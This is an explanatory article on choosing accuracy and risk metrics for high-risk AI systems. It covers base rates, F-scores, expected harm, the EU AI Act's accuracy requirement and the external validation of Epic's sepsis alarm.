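# Choosing metrics for high-risk AI systems: what a few measures can and cannot show about safety and performance

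## Performance, risk and the terms used to measure them

A metric is a number that an organisation tracks to judge how well something works or how much harm it may do. Hospitals, public agencies and car companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pick out patients who may be falling ill, benefit claims that may be fraudulent and obstacles on the road. When such a system fails, people can lose their income, their health or their lives. Nobody can check every case, so the organisation usually tracks a few metrics, and its choice of metrics largely determines which failures it will notice.

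A high-risk system is an AI system whose failure can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The European Union's AI Act also uses "high-risk" as a legal category, with its own criteria and duties. The risk depends more on how a system is used than on its software. An image classifier poses little danger when it sorts holiday photographs but a good deal when it reads chest X-rays. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an organisation deploying a ready-made model may not recognise that its own use carries risks the developer did not anticipate.

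### Why organisations follow only a few numbers

The most common reason for using only a few metrics is that people have limited attention. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large online services, advises against tracking everything a monitoring system can record, because engineers then struggle to give the important indicators enough attention. Tracking too few may leave significant behaviour unexamined, but Google's engineers typically find a handful sufficient.

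Each metric also costs money, because someone has to collect, check and explain the data. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), a guide for risk managers, recommends starting with a small set of indicators and gathering the data by hand. Many firms had instead built expensive automatic feeds from their core systems, mistakenly assuming that their indicators would never change.

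A number also needs a comparator, the human or older system whose record people compare with the new system's. A system that misses 10% of tumours may be an improvement or a setback, depending on how many tumours radiologists miss. Comparison works only if everyone reports the same metric in the same way. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) puts the number of available fairness metrics alone at more than 70, so two suppliers choosing freely might never report the same one.

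The last reason to use only a few metrics is that each one needs a decision rule. A metric is useful in practice when a particular value leads to a particular action, preferably one that managers agreed on before they saw the value. In an example from the Institute of Operational Risk, staff turnover above 20% might be reported to the risk committee, and turnover above 25% to the board. An organisation can agree on such rules for five metrics but is unlikely to do so for two hundred.

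Any short list of metrics leaves some risks out. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) therefore asks organisations to start with metrics for their most significant risks, and to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. This record is easy to neglect, but without it, people reading a dashboard can mistake a missing metric for evidence of low risk. *Framing Risk* points out that the inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is low.

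### Counting right and wrong answers

Many high-risk systems sort cases into those that need attention and those that do not. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people for a disease, and 100 of them have it. The base rate, the share of cases in which the condition is present, is 1%. The system flags 90 of the 100 people who have the disease and 495 of the 9,900 who do not.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
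|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four common measures come straight from this table:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly: (90 + 9,405) ÷ 10,000, or about 95%.
- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of true cases that it flags: 90 ÷ 100, or 90%.
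- **False positive rate** is the share of people without the disease that it flags: 495 ÷ 9,900, or 5%.
- **Precision**, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 90 ÷ 585, or about 15%.

All four figures are correct, so a supplier could truthfully advertise any of them. A doctor who receives the flags will mostly care about precision, because fewer than one in six flagged patients is ill. Accuracy is the least informative figure here, because a program that flagged nobody would score 99%, four points higher than the real system, while missing every patient who is ill.

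Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then:

precision = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Holding sensitivity at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, the same 10,000 screenings give these results:

| Base rate | True positives | False positives | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |
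| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 95% |

As the disease becomes rarer, healthy people supply almost all the flags. Precision falls from 95% to 2%, and accuracy creeps upwards.

This matters because developers often build and test their models on data with roughly equal numbers of ill and healthy cases. Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich (2026), in *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, note that the base rate in medical screening is often substantially below 1%. Balanced data help a model learn what a rare disease looks like, but a precision figure from a balanced test corresponds to the first row of the table, while the base rate in the clinic will be near that in the last row. The table is also optimistic in assuming that the ill and healthy people in the clinic resemble those in the test.

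### Thresholds, scores and uncertainty

Most systems produce a score for each case, and the **decision threshold** is the score above which the system flags the case. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, so a reported sensitivity applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC covers every threshold and does not depend on the base rate, a system with an excellent AUROC can still overwhelm a hospital ward with false alarms.

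**Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a condition, about 20 in every 100 of them turn out to have it. A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every probability predicted by a well-calibrated system would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the predicted risks would then be half the observed frequencies.

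A **confidence interval** is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance alone could have moved it. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. In the screening example, 90 detections out of 100 true cases give a 95% interval for sensitivity of roughly 83% to 94%. The false positive rate is based on 9,900 people, so its interval is much narrower, at about 4.6% to 5.4%. If the base rate were 0.1%, the same 10,000 screenings would contain only 10 true cases, and detecting 9 of them would give an interval for sensitivity of about 60% to 98%. A large test can therefore still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity if it contains few true cases. Piorkowski and colleagues observe that caveats like these tend to get lost when a score is passed on to non-experts, much as newspapers report an opinion poll without its margin of error.

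### From errors to expected harm

The measures described so far are performance measures, which show how well a system does its task. A risk measure shows how often harm occurs or could occur in use, how many people it affects and how severe it is. Wiggerthale and colleagues argue that accuracy, sensitivity, precision and AUROC all reflect how often a model errs but leave out the clinical consequences. Researchers seldom account for these consequences. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, examined 30 papers on medical classifiers from the year to November 2022 and found only one that considered the consequences of different errors when assessing the model.

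NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, takes the same approach. For a system in regular use, the amount of use matters too. Statisticians call this exposure, and count it in miles, patients, conversations or whatever unit fits. A rough formula follows:

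expected harm ≈ exposure × probability of a harmful failure × severity

A library and a pharmacy chain might use the same text-reading software, which misreads one item in every 1,000. If the library uses it on 200,000 old catalogue cards a year and the pharmacy chain uses it on 200,000 handwritten prescriptions, each gets 200 misreadings. Each of the library's errors takes up about five minutes of a librarian's time, or some 17 hours a year in total. If the pharmacists' own checks catch 19 out of 20 misread prescriptions, 10 patients a year get a wrong dose.

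The error rate is the same in both places, so measuring it more precisely would not reveal the difference between them. The rate would not reflect changes within the pharmacies either. If the chain dropped the pharmacist's check, 200 patients would receive a wrong dose instead of 10, even though the software performed exactly as before. If the chain kept the check and grew to two million prescriptions, 100 patients would receive a wrong dose.

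Where a system can err in two directions, the formula needs a term for each. Haimerl and Reich write it as follows, with costs that express how bad each type of error is:

expected risk = (cost of a false alarm × people without the condition × false positive rate) + (cost of a missed case × people with the condition × share missed)

If a missed case in the screening example counts as 50 units of harm and a false alarm as one, the system's 10 missed cases contribute 500 units and its 495 false alarms contribute 495, for a total of 995. The program that flags nobody is more accurate, but it misses all 100 cases and totals 5,000 units, about five times the expected harm.

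The conclusion depends on how the two errors are weighted. If a missed case were less than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging nobody would do less harm overall, and that might be the right choice for a mild disease with an unpleasant follow-up test. The weights can't be read from a dataset, so someone has to judge them. Under ISO 14971 and its accompanying guidance, a panel of experts can do this by sorting harms into broad levels, which often differ by a factor of ten.

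The weights given to errors also affect which threshold is best. Haimerl and Reich simulated classifiers of varying quality, first weighting the two error terms equally and then weighting missed cases ten times as heavily. Keeping the original threshold after the change produced two to three times the expected risk of the best available threshold. They used artificial error curves, so the size of the effect in a real device will differ, but the simulation shows that a team can substantially lower the risk of a finished model by adjusting its threshold, without retraining it.

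Expected harm is an average, so many small injuries and a single death can produce the same value, though most people would not regard them as equivalent. Calculating it also requires a probability, which is hard to estimate for harms that have not happened yet, as makers of driverless taxis have found.

### KPIs and KRIs

Businesses make a similar distinction between key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure performance or progress towards a target, and key risk indicators (KRIs), which measure how exposed the organisation is to a particular risk. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) illustrates the difference with customers who do not pay their bills. The value of the debts a company wrote off this quarter is a KPI, while the financial health of its 25 largest customers is a KRI, because they may show signs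 of financial trouble before they miss a payment.

Beasley and colleagues distinguish KPIs from KRIs mainly by timing. KPIs mostly measure past results, while KRIs give early warning. The Institute of Operational Risk instead distinguishes them by what they measure, and accepts that a risk indicator may measure past events. The Institute's distinction suits AI systems better, because a count of patients harmed last year is a measure of risk even though it comes too late to prevent those harms.

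The Institute also concedes that the labels depend more on how a number is used than on the number itself. It describes a bank that counts trades the other party has not yet confirmed. For the dealers who made the trades, the count is a performance indicator because it reflects their mistakes. For the staff who settle the trades, it is a risk indicator because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail. For the team that confirms the trades, it shows how well a safeguard is working.

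Missed cases in a screening programme can also measure both performance and risk. Engineers treat 10 misses in 100 as a performance figure and compare it with the specification or last year's model. The clinic's safety lead sees those misses as people going home with an untreated disease, and asks how many there will be at next year's volume and how ill they will become. A rise in the engineers' figure is therefore a warning for the safety lead. *Six steps for preventive KRIs*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, says more generally that failed key performance indicators (KPIs) are often good preventive key risk indicators (KRIs).

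Risk managers also separate leading from lagging indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm already done, such as wrong doses dispensed. A leading indicator measures weakening protection before harm occurs, such as the share of prescriptions that leave the pharmacy without a second check. Managers prefer leading indicators, but the Institute of Operational Risk considers truly leading ones rare, and adds that extrapolating a trend does not create one. Beasley and colleagues suggest finding them by working backwards from a past failure to its root cause. The closer an indicator is to that cause, the more time managers have to act, but indicators further from the harm are usually less closely linked to it.

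### Proxies and what they stand for

An outcome measure counts what happens to people, such as deaths or late diagnoses, rather than what the system outputs. Outcomes are often slow to appear, rare or hard to trace to the system. Organisations then use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to observe than the one that matters. Google's engineers, for instance, may time a web page at the server when they cannot time it on the user's screen, and so miss delays in the browser.

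Some quantities, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, cannot be measured directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls these quantities constructs and applies to computer systems the ideas that psychologists and political scientists have long used to measure them. Any number for a construct depends on assumptions about how the construct relates to things that people can observe. Construct validity is how well the number measures what it is supposed to measure, which Jacobs and Wallach insist is always a matter of degree. Tests of validity include checking whether the number covers every relevant part of the construct, whether it agrees with sound measures of the same construct, and whether it accidentally measures something else.

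Validity differs from reliability, which is the tendency of a measure to give the same result when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model that used pupils' test scores to rate an experienced New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links random error to poor reliability and systematic error to poor validity. More data usually reduces random error, which is the only kind a confidence interval describes. Systematic error can remain, as when a police force counts its arrests perfectly but uses the total to measure how many crimes people committed.

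COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used, defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest records include people whom the police arrested wrongly and omit crimes for which they arrested nobody. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing the score with another that also relies on arrests would be falsely reassuring, because the two would probably agree. Such questions of construct validity have received limited attention in AI evaluation practice, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

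Arrests were a flawed proxy for crime before anyone built a score on them. The cost of a patient's care was also a flawed proxy for the care they need, because people with poor access to doctors run up smaller bills at the same level of illness. Other proxies start out sound and fail later. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people or systems optimise for it. Suppose the pharmacy chain tracks the share of prescriptions with a recorded second check. At first the record reflects real checking. Once the chain ties bonuses to it, some staff will tick the box without reading the prescription, so the recorded share will rise while patients become less protected.

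Before launch, an organisation can detect a proxy that was wrong from the start by comparing it with an independent measure of what matters, for instance by comparing arrests with surveys of crime victims. The pharmacy's record would have passed this test on the first day and become less accurate later. To detect that decline, the organisation needs to repeat the comparison after the record has become a target for staff or a training algorithm, using a measure that is not rewarded.

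## The EU AI Act's accuracy requirement

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU to measure each system's accuracy, justify their choice of metrics in writing and tell buyers the results. The Act does not name a metric or set a minimum score, so companies must choose both and be able to defend their choices.

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as education, law enforcement and public services. Annex I lists the EU's product-safety laws. When a product covered by one of those laws needs an outside safety assessment before sale, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it. An app that checks photographs of moles for melanoma would probably fall under Annex I as a medical device.

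### What providers must do and who checks

*Article 15*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

In the EU AI Act, accuracy means more than the share of cases a system classifies correctly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) traces this broader meaning to a request that the European Commission sent to the European standards bodies. The request defines accuracy as the system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and distinguishes it from statistical accuracy. A provider could therefore report sensitivity, calibration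 or an average error in millimetres, whichever best shows that the system is fit for its intended purpose.

*Recital 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A score acceptable in 2028 may therefore be too low a few years later, once better systems are common. Under the recital, providers should also avoid misleading statements about performance figures, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and create no duties themselves.

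Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that were defined beforehand and suit the intended purpose. Without this rule, a provider could run the tests first and then choose a threshold just below the system's score.

Annex IV requires the provider to list its metrics in the technical documentation, explain why they suit the system, and state the overall accuracy it expects. The provider must also give the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom it intends the system to be used, so the maker of a melanoma app that performs worse on dark skin has to record the difference. Test reports must be dated and signed, which gives an inspector some evidence of whether the provider set its thresholds before testing.

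The instructions for use go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, while the technical documentation is mainly for regulators. A hospital may therefore learn an app's F-score without seeing the argument for using that metric. The deployer must follow the instructions and monitor how the system performs.

In most cases the provider assesses its own compliance, and nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale. Some systems, including many medical devices, need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to inspect products. After launch, national market surveillance authorities can investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems instead, such as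 those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider.

### The new dates and the missing standard

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them but left the wording of Articles 9 and 15 and Annex IV unchanged.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
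| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems will be exempt from the duties. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A company with a weak product therefore has a reason to launch it early and avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

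The Commission can also limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to Annex I products where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The melanoma app's maker might then handle accuracy largely under the EU's medical device rules.

The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to use them, but once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and a later one. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one harmonised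 standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

The accuracy standard also has a new number, and the old one now refers to a different document. In February, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, described prEN 18229-2 as a draft on accuracy and robustness that was about to go to the Commission. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, gave the title of prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency". Accuracy is now the subject of prEN 18229-4. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for prEN 18229-4 and lists robustness separately as Part 5, with the same date.

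The committee can presumably reuse text from the February draft, but it has only 16 months between the start of the new project and the first legal deadline. The process can be contentious. The draft quality management standard drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in the consultation that ended in January 2026, although the standards bodies published a final version later that year.

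Outsiders have limited means of following this work because, as ETUC notes, confidentiality rules cover all ongoing projects. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Even a finished standard is unlikely to specify how many cancers a melanoma app may miss. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for the new draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes a document for all sectors that contains terminology, requirements and guidance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to focus on procedure, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements and experts in many fields disagree about acceptable error rates.

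The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The 2026 regulation sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety law, but none for guidelines on the accuracy requirement. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not find out whether anyone was developing such benchmarks, and they found no guideline or court ruling explaining what "appropriate" means.

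### Selecting and balancing the metrics

For now, providers have to work out an appropriate level of accuracy for themselves. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide this task into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them against each other, how to measure them, and what threshold counts as acceptable. Using melanoma detection as an example, they argue that each choice involves a judgement about which harms matter, even though it looks technical.

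Suppose that 100,000 people use a melanoma app and 200 of them have melanoma. A tool that always answers "no" would be 99.8% accurate but find none of the cancers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a real app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. An Associated Press headline from March 2025 described the figure as accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may mean the share of users told they had no cancer who were in fact free of it. The tool that always answers "no" would also score 99.8% on that measure, so a buyer can't tell from this number whether the real app is good.

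The obvious remedy is to report precision and recall (another name for sensitivity), since both concern the rare cases. Many developers then combine the two into an F-score. The most common version, F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a tool can't get a high F1 by flagging everybody or almost nobody. The table compares the useless tool with two invented ones: a sparing tool that flags few people and a cautious tool that flags more.

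| Tool | Melanomas found | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 200 | 0 | 99.8% | none flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Sparing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cautious | 180 | 20 | 340 | 99.6% | 35% | 90% | 50% |

The useless tool gets a low F1 score, but the other two get equal scores, even though the cautious tool finds 80 more melanomas and causes 240 more false alarms, or three for each extra cancer found. Most patients would probably accept three unnecessary appointments to catch one melanoma, and would prefer the cautious tool.

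The ratio of three to one follows from the F1 formula and was not chosen by anyone. Under the formula, one extra detection offsets (2 ÷ F1) − 1 false alarms, which is three at an F1 of 50%, nine at 20%, and one and a half at 80%. F1 therefore gives less weight to a missed cancer as the tool improves, which is hard to justify medically.

Developers can adjust the balance with a parameter called β. Setting β to 2 gives the F2 score, which favours recall. The sparing tool has an F2 of 50% and the cautious one 68%. At an F2 of 50%, one extra detected melanoma offsets nine false alarms, not two as the value of β might suggest, and this ratio changes with the score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even a developer who knows exactly how much more one error matters than the other will struggle to express that through β, and an auditor will struggle to infer that judgement from the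 score.

Other familiar metrics also contain an exchange rate. Balanced accuracy, for example, is the average of the share of melanomas found and the share of healthy users cleared. It gives the tool that always answers "no" just 50%, the same as tossing a coin. With these 100,000 users, the metrics imply the following:

| Metric | False alarms that offset one extra melanoma found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 |
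| F1, at a score of 50% | 3 |
| F2, at a score of 50% | 9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 499 |

The figure of 499 is the number of healthy users per melanoma. If the same app were used in a specialist clinic where one patient in ten had melanoma, the ratio would drop to nine, although a missed cancer would be just as serious for the patient.

A provider can instead state the weight openly, as in the expected-risk formula, which weights missed cases and false alarms separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also find this ethically difficult, because using a single weight assumes that people can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. The objection has merit, but it also applies to every metric in the table, since each involves the same trade-off implicitly.

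The remaining option is to report precision and recall separately and set a minimum for each. This is clearest for the reader, but the provider still has to balance the two types of error when it sets the minimums. Only the cautious tool passes if the minimums are 85% recall and 30% precision, and only the sparing tool passes if they are 40% recall and 45% precision. Annex IV requires separate accuracy figures for groups of people but does not expressly require them for each type of error.

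### Measuring them on the right people

A score also depends on the test set, the cases that developers keep out of training and use to test the model. If those cases don't represent the people who will use the app, the score may be a poor guide to how well the app will work for them.

Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the training and test sets. This becomes difficult with many characteristics. Two sexes, three age bands and six skin types make 36 combinations. If the test set contained 200 melanomas spread evenly among them, each combination would have five or six. If the app found five out of six, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be about 44% to 97%, too wide to show whether it works for that group. Real cases would be spread less evenly, so some combinations might have no melanomas.

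Developers often settle for matching each characteristic separately. The test set may then contain the right shares of women and of dark-skinned people but hardly any dark-skinned women, so the provider could overlook poor performance in that group. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some important characteristics are less obvious, such as the device that took the photograph.

If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, the model may do well partly because it was trained on images of that patient's skin. Keeping all of a patient's photographs in one set gives a better estimate of how the model will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the sets by type of image.

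Developers commonly estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw many new test sets at random from the cases they have, allowing repeats, then calculate the score on each and see how much it varies. Like any confidence interval, the resulting range reflects only chance variation, so it can be narrow even if the developer never photographed some of the groups who will use the app.

### Deciding what is good enough

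The acceptance threshold is the lowest test result at which the provider will put the system on the market. It is separate from the decision threshold, which applies to individual cases. Of the four choices, it relates most directly to the word "appropriate" in Article 15.

The natural first step is to compare the app with the people who do the job now, but someone has to decide which people. Matching an average dermatologist is easier than matching the best one. The accuracy needed also depends on the app's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if a family doctor notices a suspicious mole. An app that replaces the yearly examination should outperform the dermatologists, but one that only supplements visits to the family doctor could be less accurate and still do some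 good. If the app does something that nobody did before, there is nothing to compare it with, and the provider has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

Statistical uncertainty can also affect whether a tool passes. The cautious tool found 180 of 200 melanomas, a recall of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. If the provider set the minimum recall at 88%, the tool would pass if judged by the estimate but fail if judged by the lower end of the interval. Article 9(8) requires the provider to set the threshold in advance, but does not specify which of these two figures must meet it.

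The provider must also decide whether the threshold applies to the whole population or to every group within it. Applying it to every group requires enough cases in each. It also may not make the system fairer by every measure, because measures of fairness can conflict, as Amsterdam found with its welfare-fraud model.

### Whether the wording is too open

The best reason for leaving the metric open is that high-risk systems do very different things. A melanoma app sorts people into two groups, while exam-marking software assigns grades. No single metric suits both, and a minimum recall that makes sense for detecting cancer could seriously harm people if applied to a system that accuses them of fraud. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that fixed metrics or uniform thresholds can't work across the whole Act.

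EU product law has also long taken this approach, usually stating the result a product must achieve and leaving the technical details to standards. But according to the Commission's guide to product rules, the legal wording should be precise enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance even where no standard exists. Article 15 does not clearly meet that condition, because two competent inspectors could disagree about whether the sparing tool's 50% recall is appropriate, and nothing in the text would resolve their disagreement.

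The main worry is that companies will declare whichever number makes their system look best. The Act deals reasonably well with the crudest cases. If a provider advertised 99.8% accuracy for a rare-disease tool that always answers "no", it would have to explain in its documentation why accuracy was an appropriate metric for a rare disease, and any competent notified body would reject the explanation.

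The problem would be harder to catch if the maker of the sparing tool declared an F1 of 50%, noted that researchers commonly use F1 and that existing standards recommend metrics of this kind, and showed that a competitor scored 45%. Every statement could be true while the tool missed half the melanomas. The Act requires a justification but does not specify what it should contain, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that outside reviewers may lack the access and resources to examine one properly. Providers of many Annex III systems assess their own systems, and in those cases nobody else has to look at the justification until a regulator asks for it.

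The case for flexibility is much stronger for thresholds than for disclosure. Acceptable error rates vary by use, but any provider of a system that gives yes-or-no answers could publish its counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Buyers could then calculate whichever metric they preferred and recalculate precision for their own base rate. The accuracy standard or the Commission's guidelines could recommend publishing these counts without favouring any metric, although systems that write text or rank options would need a different form of disclosure.

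The US framework from NIST is looser still because it is voluntary. Its Measure function, which covers testing and tracking risks, also leaves the choice of metrics to the organisation. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023, and ETUC notes that NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion, but these topics do not affect how to choose an accuracy metric.

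The voluntary framework goes further than the wording of Article 15 by advising organisations to reassess regularly whether their metrics are still appropriate, and to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not help develop the system. Before the app reached any patients, such a reviewer might well ask the sparing tool's maker why it chose F1.

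## The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, offers an alarm that uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed the first version, which later performed much worse in independent tests than in Epic's own.

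That version gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it several times an hour. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means a patient with sepsis would usually score higher than one without it.

### The test in Michigan

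In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the alarm in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They went back through 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the alarm's scores with patients' outcomes. The AUROC was only 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* centred its summary on the gap between this result and the claimed accuracy.

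The hospital had set the alarm to sound at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At that setting the alarm flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. These totals are enough to rebuild the table of errors:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
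| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% and precision 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 93% for an alarm that never sounded.

Most of the 843 patients caught by the alarm did not need the alarm, because doctors had already given them timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 stays the alarm flagged.

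Part of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but billing codes were imprecise and did not capture what matters to patients. A later hospital study that also used diagnosis codes found an AUROC of 0.83, close to Epic's figures.

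Anyone who had read beyond the AUROC should have expected the low precision. Aquino, in the pathologists' magazine *CAP Today*, described an Epic report in which precision was 16% at a threshold of 4%. Raising the threshold to 40% increased precision to 50%.

### Predictions that follow the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The first version of the alarm used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so the patient's score rises at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the time of the score's rise with the time the criteria were met will record a correct prediction 45 minutes ahead, but the doctor has learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the data used to make the prediction already contained information about the answer.

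*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then recalculated the results using only the earlier scores.

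| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figures in the top row include scores from patients who already had sepsis, so they have little bearing on early warning. In the bottom row, the AUROC is slightly worse than chance. Precision is about the same as the base rate, so a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as one picked at random.

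Leakage probably does not explain the whole fall. Fewer test results are available early in a stay, so prediction is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The orders are also an imperfect proxy for suspicion of sepsis, since US quality rules encourage hospitals to act early and some of the lactate tests may have been precautions.

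*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the first version in two county emergency departments and also found that the alarm came late. The median warning time was zero minutes. About 31% of the visits with an alert involved sepsis at some point, but precision fell to 7.6% when only sepsis within a six-hour window was counted.

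Patients may also meet the formal criteria too late for those criteria to be a good prediction target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical definition. A model that always predicted that moment an hour ahead would still alert six hours after the clinicians, on average, would have started treatment.

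### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, according to Epic, each hospital chooses its own threshold and staff might have missed the 183 patients without the alarm. The second point is fair, but changing the threshold could not have fixed the alarm, because an AUROC of 0.63 already reflects performance at every threshold.

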